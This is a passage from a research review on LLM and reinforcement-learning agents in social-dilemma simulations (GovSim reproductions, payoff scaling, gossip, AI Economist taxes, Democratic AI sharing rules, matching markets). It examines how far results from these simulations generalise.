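The instruction is to imagine everyone acting alike, but it also includes the sustainable limit, which agents would otherwise have to work out. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim to test another way of coordinating agents, leaves the instruction out because it gives agents this reasoning. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that moral reasoning helps, since giving agents the limit alone might have improved results as much.

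### Repeating the fishery with other models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishery with eight of the original models and four new ones. They had little computing time and made only three runs in most conditions. The table shows how many months the stock lasted on average.

| Model | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
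| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B (new) | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (new) | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini (new) | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (new) | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Both original claims held up in the fishery. Among the models from the first study, only GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o survived without the instruction, and several of the others survived with it. Another reproduction, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also largely confirmed the results on model size.

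After three successful runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. But four models went from collapsing in every run to surviving in every run, which is hard to attribute to chance. The results for the two Qwen models are less certain because the paper's text and tables contradict each other.

The instruction added between 0 and 11 months of survival, depending on the model. The average gain was 4.6 months, with a standard deviation of 4.9 between models. The instruction made no difference for the Llama 2 models, which collapsed even when the prompt gave them the limit, or for the three strongest models, which survived without it. A team that tested only one of these groups would have concluded that the instruction does not affect survival.

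Survival time also doesn't reflect the instruction's benefit for GPT-4o. Its agents lasted all 12 months with or without the instruction, but the average catch per agent rose from 71 tons to 116 with it. Without the instruction, the agents had fished too cautiously.

Curvo and colleagues then translated the instructions into Japanese, expecting that a language associated with a more collectivist culture might encourage cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 again survived for 12 months, GPT-4o for 11 and GPT-4o-mini for only one, and the researchers concluded that the language made no significant difference. Catches changed more than survival times, with DeepSeek-V3's falling from 119 tons per agent to 86 and GPT-4o's rising from 71 to 87. The researchers report no measure of variation for the Japanese runs, so these changes may be due to chance.

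### Mixed groups and household rubbish

The next experiment mixed strong and weak models in the same fishery, without the universalisation instruction.

| Group | Average months survived |
|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

GPT-4o-mini overfished in the first month, before the agents could talk. In the discussion that followed, the stronger agents often persuaded it to take less, but when two or more of the agents were GPT-4o-mini, the stock was usually too low by then.

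DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo seemed interchangeable when each played only with its own copies, but when one weak partner, GPT-4o-mini, joined the group, the fishery collapsed for GPT-4-turbo and not for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4-turbo may have failed because it didn't reduce its catch after its partner overfished. If GPT-4o-mini takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake recovers to 80. If all five agents then keep to the old limit of 10 tons each, they leave 30, which grow to 60, and then 10, which grow to 20. They empty the lake in the fourth month, close to the observed average of 3.7. Curvo and colleagues write that strong agents cut their catch when necessary, which would explain why the DeepSeek-V3 groups survived.

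Their last experiment reversed the fishery task. Five housemates had to remove rubbish that built up each month, and the house became unlivable if the rubbish reached 100 units. Of the 11 models they tested in both settings, three survived every fishery run, but eight survived every run with rubbish. GPT-4o-mini and both Llama 3 models had needed the instruction in the fishery but managed without it here.

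Curvo and colleagues compare this to loss aversion, the human tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. They also noticed agents proposing to take turns with the rubbish, as people do with household chores, which never happened in the fishery. A simpler possibility is that an agent tends to name large numbers, which would empty the lake but keep the house clean. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed both the story and whether the safe choice was a large or small number. In either case, the claim that only the largest models sustain a shared resource holds for the fishery but not for the household version.

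### The same game in larger or smaller numbers

In theory, multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should not change how agents play. The number cancels out of the cooperation threshold (T − R)/(T − P), for example. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* to build a test in which the theoretically correct effect is zero.

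Han and colleagues had five models each play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and wrote the prompts in five languages, for 10,000 games in total. In each game, an agent also read either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show how much more agents cooperated when told they were cooperative than when told they were selfish.

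| Model | Cooperation, lowest to highest scale average | Persona effect, factors up to 0.1 | Persona effect, factors from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22.2 points | +20.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

The scale affected every model's behavior by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were of ordinary size, while Qwen moved slightly in the other direction. These shifts partly cancelled out, so the average over all five models varied by only 15 points.

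The persona results matter more for this question because an instruction to be cooperative is itself an intervention. With the smallest penalties, the instruction backfired in all five models. With larger ones, it worked in Claude and Gemini, made almost no difference in GPT and still backfired in Qwen and Grok. A researcher who tested Gemini at only one scale could report either a gain of 22 points or a loss of 46 from the same instruction in the same game.

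Han and colleagues did not establish why the instruction backfires. The interrogation story may be part of the reason, since a "cooperative" suspect is usually one who confesses, and confessing is the defecting move in the classic version of the dilemma. That could explain the results for Qwen and Grok, but not why the effect for Claude and Gemini changes sign with the size of the numbers.

Sensitivity to scale also varied about twofold between languages within each model. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but then told agents to maximise their reward, which weakens this as evidence about the effect of language. The problem does not affect comparisons between scales within one language.

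### When payoffs hardly matter

Agents that respond to a change that doesn't affect incentives may also ignore one that does. *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) reports such a case in a donation game, where an agent can give up a credit to benefit its partner. In full games, nearly every agent gave in every round except the last. This barely changed across twelve versions of the prompt, including some that altered the costs and benefits of giving or spelled out all the payoffs.

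This is a problem for any intervention that works through incentives, such as a fine, a tax or a contract. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gains 1 point, a fine of more than 1 should make cooperation the better choice. But an agent that ignores payoffs won't respond to the fine. Another may cooperate because the prompt calls defection an offence, and would have done so for a fine of 0.01. A researcher could check whether the incentive or the wording matters by keeping the rest of the rule's text the same and reducing the fine until defecting scores higher again. If cooperation stays high, the incentive didn't raise it.

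The evidence that agents are indifferent to payoffs comes from one family of games. Few agents in those games refused to give, so better payoffs, punishment or reputation could hardly have increased giving. In other experiments, language models have behaved in line with their incentives, as with the contracts in *CoopEval*. But those contracts came with new text and a vote, so that experiment does not isolate the effect of the payoffs.

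### Separating the rule from the agent's response

Wu and Xiao propose a way to study the two parts of an intervention separately. For an intervention that works through one channel, such as gossip, they write its effect in a population of N agents as

E(N) = q(N) × Δ(N)

Here q is the share of decisions that the information reaches, and Δ is how much an agent changes its behaviour when it receives the information. With several channels, the total effect is the sum of their separate effects plus any interactions between them. Researchers can often calculate q from the program, but they must measure Δ for each model.

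A larger population can remove almost all of an intervention's effect just by lowering q, the share of decisions in which an agent has heard about its partner. In a rule-based simulation where each victim of a defection told four other agents, q fell from 75% to 1.3% as the population grew from 10 to 1,000. Gossip lowered giving by 39 points in the small population, because agents refused to help known defectors, but by less than 1 point in the large one. With a record visible to everyone, the reduction stayed near 48 points.

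According to their theory, gossip fails at a population proportional to the number of agents each report reaches multiplied by how long the report lasts. The first simulations, in which agents remembered at most 20 reports, did not match this prediction, possibly because new reports displaced old ones. The second simulations gave agents unlimited memory and matched it closely, but they also measured failure differently, so the memory limit may not fully explain the earlier mismatch.

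The same thing happened with language-model agents. One scripted defector led to ten refusals in a group of 8, but gossip affected none of the 945 decisions in a group of 64.

To measure Δ, Wu and Xiao asked models for single decisions. On four of the six systems they tested, between 92% and 100% of agents gave when they knew nothing about their partner, and none gave after reading that the partner had kept its credit in an earlier round. With Claude Opus 4.8, the share of agents giving fell only to 50%. DeepSeek V4 Flash stopped giving if it could reason before answering, but always gave if it could not.

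Small differences in how a reputation system displays reports also changed how often models gave. In a population of 1,000, DeepSeek's reasoning version never gave when told that three participants had complained about a partner, but gave 88% of the time when the sentence said 3 of the 1,000 participants (0.3%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also never gave when they saw only the count, and gave 17% and 4% of the time when they saw the percentage. A reputation system that shows percentages could become less effective as a community grows, for some models and not others, even if every agent sees every report.

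### Are newer models more consistent?

Some of these failures may disappear as models improve. DeepSeek-V3 sustained a fishery that the Llama 2 models destroyed with or without help. Wu and Xiao found that some effects kept the same direction across model versions. A bad report about the current partner still reduced giving, and a report about somebody else still had little effect. Findings about the direction of an effect may therefore hold for later models too.

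Levels of giving were less stable. The share of agents that gave without any information rose from about 60% to 93% within days, although the model's name had not changed. A model reacted strongly to percentages in one version but not in another.

The other 2026 results give little support to the idea that newer models behave more alike. Changing the format of the persona hardly affected DeepSeek V3.2, but it changed cooperation by 75 points in GPT-5.2, a model of about the same age. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports that in one version of a modified GovSim, groups lasted an average of 2.8 rounds with Qwen 3.5 Flash, 7.6 with GPT-5.4 Nano and 10.8 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

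Better reasoning does not reliably lead to cooperation, according to experiments that *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a study in which reasoning models avoided paying to punish others and contributed less than other models, which lowered everyone's payoffs. But reasoning made DeepSeek more responsive to a bad report, so it can strengthen one intervention and weaken another.

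Many of the models in these studies are small or inexpensive versions, and none of the studies tested the most capable models of late 2026, which may well be less sensitive to formatting and units. But even if each model were perfectly consistent, different models could still respond differently to the same intervention, as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo responded differently to a weaker partner.

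## Do policies learned in a simulation work with new agents and with people?

In the studies so far, researchers chose the interventions themselves. An algorithm can also search for one by trying many tax rates or sharing rules in a simulation and keeping whichever scores best. This risks overfitting, because the search favours rules that suit the particular agents in the simulation. The chosen policy may then work badly with other agents, just as a statistical model that matches accidental features of its training data predicts new data badly.

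### How a search exploits its simulator

Suppose a policy's measured gain in a simulation is m = g + q. The part g would carry over to other agents, while q comes from quirks of the simulated ones. If g and q vary independently between candidate policies and follow normal distributions with mean zero, the part of a measured gain that we should expect to carry over is

m × σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_q²)

In an invented example, g, the part of a gain that carries over, has a standard deviation of 3 points, and q, the part that doesn't, has a standard deviation of 4. On average, 9/(9 + 16), or 36%, of a measured gain then carries over.

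| Policies tried | Expected measured gain of the best | Part that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 | 8.8 |

A longer search still finds better policies here, but it also widens the gap between the measured gain and the real gain. More runs would not reveal this gap, because q is a systematic error.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), simulators were learned from 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. Walking policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes under real physics. A tax planner could fail similarly if its simulated taxpayers never did something that other taxpayers do.

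### A planner and taxpayers that learn together

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the AI Economist the "conceptual anchor" for work in which a policymaker and the agents it governs both learn. Zheng, Trott and colleagues introduced it in *The AI Economist* (2020) with one map and four agents. In a longer version (2021), also titled *The AI Economist*, they added more maps and named the world Gather-Trade-Build.

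In that world, agents walk around a grid and collect wood and stone. One unit of each makes a house, which earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Agents can also sell materials to one another. Every action costs labour, and an agent with C coins and L units of accumulated labour has the utility

(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

The risk aversion parameter η, set at 0.23, determines how quickly extra coins lose value. An episode has ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, without seeing the agents' skills. At the end of the year, all agents receive an equal share of the revenue.

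The planner's goal measures welfare, not cooperation. It is usually equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0, when one agent owns everything, to 1, when all own the same amount. An alternative goal is average utility, with more weight on poorer agents.

Training is unstable because each change in taxes changes what the agents should do, and their response changes which taxes are best. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties gradually:

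1. Agents first learned without taxes, while the cost of labour rose step by step.
2. The planner then set almost random rates, at first no higher than 10%, so that agents learned to respond to many tax levels.
3. As the randomness decreased, the planner learned which rates raised welfare. It and the agents continued to adapt to each other for about a billion steps in the 2021 version.

Low-skilled agents learned to gather and sell materials, while high-skilled agents learned to buy them and build. Some agents also reduced their tax bills by alternating between years of high and low income.

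### The check against Saez's formula

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the tax rate on an extra coin earned at income z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z))

G is the weight that society places on people earning more than z. The term a reflects how many people earn about z compared with how many earn more. The elasticity e measures how strongly income falls as taxes rise. If G = 0.5 and a = 1.5, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a tax rate of 40%, and an elasticity of 1 gives 25%.

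The formula is optimal in a one-step economy where each agent decides once how much to work and no agent's choice affects another's. Zheng and colleagues built such an economy with 100 agents, and the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes and welfare as the formula. The search can therefore find a known optimum, but this experiment doesn't test whether agents in the larger world respond to taxes as any other population would.

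In the larger world, agents trade, so one agent's taxes affect another's income and the formula is no longer optimal. The planner's gains over it were:

| Version | Agents | Equality × productivity | Weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, one map | 4 | 16% | – |
| 2021, Open-Quadrant map | 4 | 12% | 8% |
| 2021, Open-Quadrant map | 10 | 8.6% | 2% |

The 2021 version also had four scenarios on a second layout, Split-World, where water separates ten agents into two groups with unequal resources. This brought the total to six scenarios, with two population sizes. The planner achieved the highest welfare in all six, although in one its lead over US federal tax rates was not significant when measured by equality times productivity.

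The drop from 16% to 12% may partly reflect a stronger Saez baseline. In 2020, the team estimated the elasticity from the agents' incomes. In 2021, it searched for the value that gave the Saez taxes their best result. In the four-agent scenario this was about 3, whereas a standard estimate would have been 0.87.

Zheng and colleagues trained a new planner in each of these six scenarios, so the results test the method more than any particular policy. The planners set different taxes depending, for example, on which agents lived in the richer half of the map. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence that the method adapts. But overfitted policies would also differ between scenarios, and adaptation can only be distinguished from overfitting by testing one scenario's taxes in another.

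Zheng and colleagues wrote that their tax results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy", and that conclusions from these simulated worlds should not be applied to any actual economy.

### When the taxpayers change

In *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (2023), Zhao, Trott and colleagues kept the four-agent world but changed the agents. Some had a different risk aversion η (originally 0.23). Others were trained with a higher α (originally 0.025), which makes behaviour more random. Each row of the table is a tax policy, each column is a type of agent it was tested on, and the scores are equality times productivity.

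| Policy | Original | η = 0.11 | η = 0.19 | η = 0.27 | α = 0.25 | α = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
| US federal | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| AI Economist, trained on original agents | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Trained on η = 0.11 | 253 | 683 | 506 | 140 | 255 | 129 |
| Trained on η = 0.19 | 308 | 665 | 543 | 82 | 256 | 131 |
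| Trained on η = 0.27 | 339 | 603 | 477 | 137 | 266 | 129 |
| Trained on α = 0.25 | 324 | 625 | 501 | 121 | 263 | 128 |
| Trained on α = 2.5 | 104 | 636 | 246 | 49 | 251 | 135 |
| Robust policy | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

Several policies overfitted badly to the agents they were trained on. The policy trained on agents with η = 0.11 was the best for them, but it scored 253 with the original agents, well below the 326 those agents scored without taxes. The policy trained on the most random agents was also the best for them, but it scored only 104 with the original agents.

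The policy trained on the original agents scored 18% more than no taxes with those agents, but 24% less when η rose from 0.23 to 0.27. Its training score did not predict this failure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such policies fail to generalise to unseen agents. For this policy, the table supports the narrower conclusion that it failed badly with one new type of agent but still beat Saez with the other four.

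Its lead over Saez was also only about 1% with the original agents, compared with 12% and 16% in the earlier papers. The reason is unclear, but the size of the original gain evidently depends on details of the training or the comparison.

### Training against the worst plausible response

Zhao and colleagues trained the planner in the last row of the table to expect imperfect agents. They illustrate the idea with Samuelson's game, in which the planner chooses a row and an agent chooses a column. Each cell lists the planner's payoff first.

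| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| **Bottom** | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

The agent always does better by choosing Left, so a planner that expects it to do so chooses Top and gets 100 points. But the agent loses only 1 point by choosing Right, and a planner that chose Top then gets 50 instead of 100. Bottom gives the planner 99 whatever the agent does, so it is better on average if the agent chooses Right more than 2% of the time.

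For larger games, Zhao and colleagues need a set of responses that the planner should be ready for. They start from coarse correlated equilibria. These are patterns of joint behaviour, possibly coordinated, in which no agent would gain on average by switching to one fixed action. They then add patterns in which an agent could gain a little, up to a limit ε. This allows for agents that make small mistakes or have slightly different goals. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

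maximise over policies: the lowest planner payoff among all responses in the set

With ε of at least 1 in Samuelson's game, the set includes Right, so the planner chooses Bottom.

To find bad responses in the tax world, the researchers trained the agents to reduce the planner's payoff as well as to increase their own. An agent's training reward was

(λ × own payoff − planner's payoff) / (1 + λ)

The algorithm adjusts λ during training to control how much income an agent gives up to hurt the planner. The larger λ is, the more the agent puts its own income ahead of hurting the planner. Without this limit, the planner would prepare for agents that try to hurt it regardless of the effect on their own income.

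The robust policy avoided the worst failures in the table. Zhao and colleagues report that it raised welfare by 15%, which matches its gain over no taxes with the original agents (375 against 326). With the new agent types, the gain ranged from 1% to 23%. The policy scored 8% higher than Saez at η = 0.11 but 13% lower at η = 0.27.

Zhao and colleagues write that their policy came within a standard error of the best result for every type of agent, but their table contradicts this. At η = 0.27, for instance, their policy scored 164 with a standard error of 9, while Saez scored 189. The researchers had also used that type to select their trained models and choose ε, so it wasn't new to the method. For every method, they dropped the worst six of nine evaluation runs, so the table shows only how well a policy can do when training succeeds.

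Zhao and colleagues prove that worst-case responses can be found efficiently in a class of games called smooth games. Their tax experiment used ordinary reinforcement learning instead of the theorem's algorithm, so it doesn't have that guarantee. The simulated world also stayed the same, so the result concerns robustness to new taxpayers. Zhao and colleagues leave changes in the rules of the game to future work.

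In a related project, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) varied the numbers in the simulation instead. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, they trained planners to set US pandemic restrictions and subsidies, and reported that simple learned policies still did well when the simulation over- or underestimated infection rates.

### Language models as taxpayers and planner

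Later work has mostly improved the planner or changed the agents. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new planning method in the AI Economist's own world. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes another successor, in which seven reinforcement-learning methods all produced higher welfare than two older techniques in the configurations tested. These comparisons show which planner is better in a given world, but not whether its policy would work elsewhere.

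*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the taxpayers and the planner with language models. There were up to 100 workers, each with a persona, such as an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. Their skills followed the distribution of US incomes in census data. Each worker chose how many hours to work, and the planner adjusted seven tax rates after every "year" of 128 steps. Neither model's weights changed, so they learned only from past results in their prompts.

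The planner reached 90% of the best achievable welfare when workers had 128 steps to adapt to each tax schedule, but only 62% when they had 8. In a test of the planner's prompt, it reached 84.9% when told both to explore new rates and to settle on the best ones, but 63.0% without the instruction to settle.

According to the paper's abstract, welfare was higher than under Saez taxes, but according to its list of contributions, the results were similar. The Saez taxes used an elasticity estimated once, by regression. In Gather-Trade-Build, an elasticity estimated this way was far from the value that worked best, so the comparison may again favour the learned policy.

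All of these experiments used one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both the workers and the planner. Census data made the workers' skills realistic, but their reactions to taxes still came from Llama. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, warns that simulated behaviour can reflect quirks of the underlying model instead of the population being studied. A planner searching for the best taxes will tend to exploit those quirks.

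### The AI Economist's taxes with human players

The 2020 study also tested a learned tax policy on people, recruited in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Groups of four played for real money under no taxes, US federal taxes, Saez taxes and the AI policy, in random order. But Zheng and colleagues had to change the game considerably:

| Feature | Simulated agents | People |
|---|---|---|
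| Trade | Yes | No |
| Labour costs | Every action | Building only, at a 50% higher cost |
| Length | 1,000 steps | 3,000 steps in five minutes |
| AI taxes | Planner can change them each year | One fixed schedule |
| Income brackets | Original limits | Limits divided by three |

The bracket limits were divided by three for the human players because they earned less than the simulated agents. The players also saw how many more houses they could profitably build.

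The first batch had 58 participants and 57 episodes, and the second had 57 participants and 68 episodes. In the first, the AI policy led to significantly higher equality times productivity than no taxes did, and about the same as the Saez policy. In the second, it produced significantly higher weighted utility than all three alternatives.

The 16% lead over Saez therefore did not appear in the human experiment, but this isn't clear evidence of overfitting. Even in simulation, the fixed schedule was only competitive with Saez. Part of the AI policy's advantage had also come from trade, since under Saez taxes the best builder gathered more materials itself and bought less from poorer agents. Human players couldn't trade, and they blocked one another's access to materials more often than the simulated agents did.

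Two choices in the analysis weaken the positive results. Zheng and colleagues excluded 14 episodes in which total income was below 1,000 coins, mainly to remove players with connection problems. But taxes can affect income, so this rule may have removed some genuine failures. In the first batch, they also ran significance tests on individual participants, even though all four players in an episode share one score.

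Since both the players and the game changed, the experiment can't show which change mattered. Two studies from Google DeepMind come closer to changing only the players.

### A sharing rule that people voted for

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. One player received 10 coins per round, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. The game added 60% to whatever players put into a common fund, and a sharing rule determined how much each player got back.

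The researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. A planner then searched for the sharing rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. New groups of people played one game under this rule and one under a rival rule, then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again. The researchers added the new data to the training set and repeated the process.

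The final rule paid players according to the share of their own coins that they contributed, so a poor player who gave everything did well. Players who gave less than about half got almost nothing back. It won the overall vote against every rival:

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% of 776 |
| Each player gets back their own contribution plus 60% | 60.8% of 740 |
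| Payment by share of own coins contributed | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| Rule trained on selfish virtual players | 57.2% of 736 participants |
| Human referees trained for about an hour | 63.3% of 244 participants |

People played the same game as the virtual players, with the same payoffs, group size and number of rounds, so the votes are good evidence that the rule works with new people in that game, but not that it works in other games. The votes also measured popularity, which may differ from cooperation or welfare. Where inequality was greatest, the AI's rule got 47.4% of the vote against the third rule in the table, which was not significantly different from a tie.

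The comparison with selfish virtual players tests directly whether a policy fits its simulated agents, because the two planners differed only in whether their virtual players imitated people or maximised their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, the planner trained on selfish agents paid mostly the three poorer players. Real people who started rich soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. When players started with equal amounts, the two planners' rules were about equally popular. The wrong model of behaviour therefore did harm in only some versions of the game.

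Training with more human-like agents does not always produce better policies. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares several models of human behaviour in simulated driving and in handing over objects. Robot policies trained with the most human-like models did not consistently score highest, even when the test used those same models.

### Sustaining a common pool

In a later study, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, used a pool that could run out. It starts with its maximum of 200 units. Each round, a planner distributes units among four players, who can keep them or return some. Returned units grow by 40%, and the game ends early if the pool is empty. The simple comparison rules gave player i

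w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player i's share of the last round's returns)

where R is the current size of the pool. With w = 1, everyone gets an equal amount, and with w = 0, players get units in proportion to what they returned.

The first experiment had 640 participants, with 40 groups under each of four rules. Under equal division, most games collapsed and only 5% lasted all 40 rounds. Proportional division kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players, because a player who returned nothing once got nothing from then on. The learned planner excluded such players for only a few rounds. Under the planner, players earned about 150% more in total than under proportional division, the best of the simple rules, and inequality was lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4.

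People and virtual players again played the same game. After studying the planner's behaviour, the researchers wrote a simple substitute, w = (R/200)^22, where R is the number of units left in the pool and w is the share of the pool divided equally. That share is 32% when 190 units are left, 10% at 180, and almost nothing at 100. Neither the people nor the virtual players had played under this rule before. In a second experiment, people earned about as much under it as under the planner, as simulations with the virtual players had predicted. A retrained planner later produced slightly higher earnings, but people found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand.

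Players who learn how a planner works may try to exploit it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* relays a warning that models of people built by imitation are not robust to opponents who expect to be modelled. The final experiment gives some evidence on this, because the same groups played three games in a row. From the first game to the third, earnings rose under the retrained planner and fell under proportional division. Players therefore didn't learn to defeat the planner in that time, but they knew only its general aim, not how it made decisions.

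That experiment also changed the length of the game. Instead of always lasting 40 rounds, each game lasted at least 25 and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. The planner did better than proportional division in all three games, so its advantage survived a small change of environment. All participants came from the United Kingdom or the United States, and Koster and colleagues caution that the same principles may not hold in more complex settings. The policy would need to be redesigned even for the earlier voting game, because its generosity depends on how much is left in the pool, and the voting game has no pool that lasts from one round to the next.

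## On what grounds do researchers generalise from one simulation?

Koster and colleagues were able to test their sharing rules on new people who played almost the same game. Researchers who cannot run such a test usually offer an argument instead, which may rest on a theorem that covers many games, a cause that also operates elsewhere, the realism of the simulation, or an analogy between the simulated world and the real one. Each of these can support a wider claim only with evidence about the agents and settings that the claim covers.

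### Theorems that cover many games

A theorem holds for every game that meets its conditions, so a researcher who proves that a rule makes cooperation the best choice in all games of a certain kind doesn't need to sample more of them to confirm it. But agents may not behave as the theorem assumes.

Whether a theorem justifies generalising from one simulation depends partly on what it proves. *CoopEval*'s theorem shows only that cooperative equilibria exist, so each agent still has to predict what the others will do. Agents don't need to make that prediction if the theorem is about dominant strategies, because no other strategy can do better than a dominant one, whatever the other players do.

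Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested predictions of this kind in matching markets, which pair two sides without using prices. These markets show how well theory can predict the behaviour of language models, although they are not social dilemmas. Five job seekers ranked five companies, and a rule turned the rankings into pairs. In two other versions, students ranked high schools or parents ranked nursery schools. An agent could submit a false ranking if it expected to gain from it.

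Whether an applicant can gain by lying depends on the matching rule. Suppose Ana prefers company X to company Y, but X prefers someone else. Under the Boston rule, which Boston once used to assign school places, every acceptance is final. While X is rejecting Ana, Y gives its only place to Ben, although it would have preferred Ana. She could have had Y by falsely ranking it first. Under deferred acceptance, Y holds Ben's application provisionally and drops him when Ana applies. Ana loses nothing by ranking X first, and honesty is a dominant strategy for every applicant.

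The experiment used two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and five sets of preferences. It ran 100 markets for each combination of model, preferences, story and rule. All agents knew everyone's preferences, which made lying as easy as possible. For comparison, the researchers also let agents negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds.

A matching is stable if no two agents would both prefer each other to their current partners. Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of markets in every combination. Free negotiation with randomly assigned conversation partners never did so in more than 60% of markets. When applicants chose whom to talk to, negotiation sometimes did as well as deferred acceptance, but only with certain preferences.

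The next table shows how often applicants reported their true rankings. The adjusted version of deferred acceptance cancels applications that block another applicant and then fail. This gives applicants better matches, but they can sometimes benefit from misreporting their rankings.

| Rule | Can lying pay? | Truthful language models | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants choose in random order | No | 99–100% | 40–60% |
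| Deferred acceptance | No | 95% | about 55% |
| Adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles (applicants swap their priorities) | No | roughly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |

The two rows for deferred acceptance allow a direct comparison of models and people, because both had the same instructions and preferences. People were more honest under the adjusted rule, where lying can help, than under the original, where it can't. The models were more honest under the original, as the theory implies. Under the Boston rule, many models lied, and those that did usually got a partner they preferred to the one they would have got by being honest.

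Theory's predictions were less accurate when the rule was complicated. Honesty is also the dominant strategy under top trading cycles, but Gemini lied more often there than under the adjusted rule. The story used to present the problem also affected the results, although the mathematics stayed the same. Across all conditions, 60% of matchings were efficient for applicants in the job market, compared with 67% in each of the two school versions.

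The models' reasoning sometimes named the rule and its dominant strategy, although the instructions mentioned neither. The models may have behaved as theory predicts partly because their training data included the theory. Hoshino and colleagues see this as a reason to publish explanations of new rules. It is also a reason to expect less of a rule that no textbook covers.

People have more trouble when theory predicts an equilibrium without a dominant strategy. In one experiment that Hoshino and colleagues review, people playing under the Boston rule avoided honest rankings but did not find the best dishonest ones, even after repeated practice. This distinction may explain part of *CoopEval*'s ranking, since a good contract makes cooperation a dominant strategy but repetition does not.

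### Causes that also operate elsewhere

Toxicologists use their knowledge of how a poison works to draw conclusions about people from experiments on rats, even though rats are not a random sample of species. A researcher could similarly argue that mediation works by making it impossible to take goods without delivering any, so it should help wherever such cheating is the problem.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls a cause's stable tendency to produce an effect its capacity. Aspirin has the capacity to relieve headaches, even if something prevents it from doing so in a particular patient. On this view, a simulation removes outside influences so researchers can see what one cause does on its own.

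Knowing that a cause has the capacity to produce an effect does not show whether it will do so in a new setting. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, argues that accounts based on capacities or mechanisms leave two problems unsolved: the experimental system and the target differ in ways that affect the outcome, and researchers know only a little about the target. The paper proposes comparative process tracing, a method that the philosopher Daniel Steel develops at length in his book *Across the Boundaries*.

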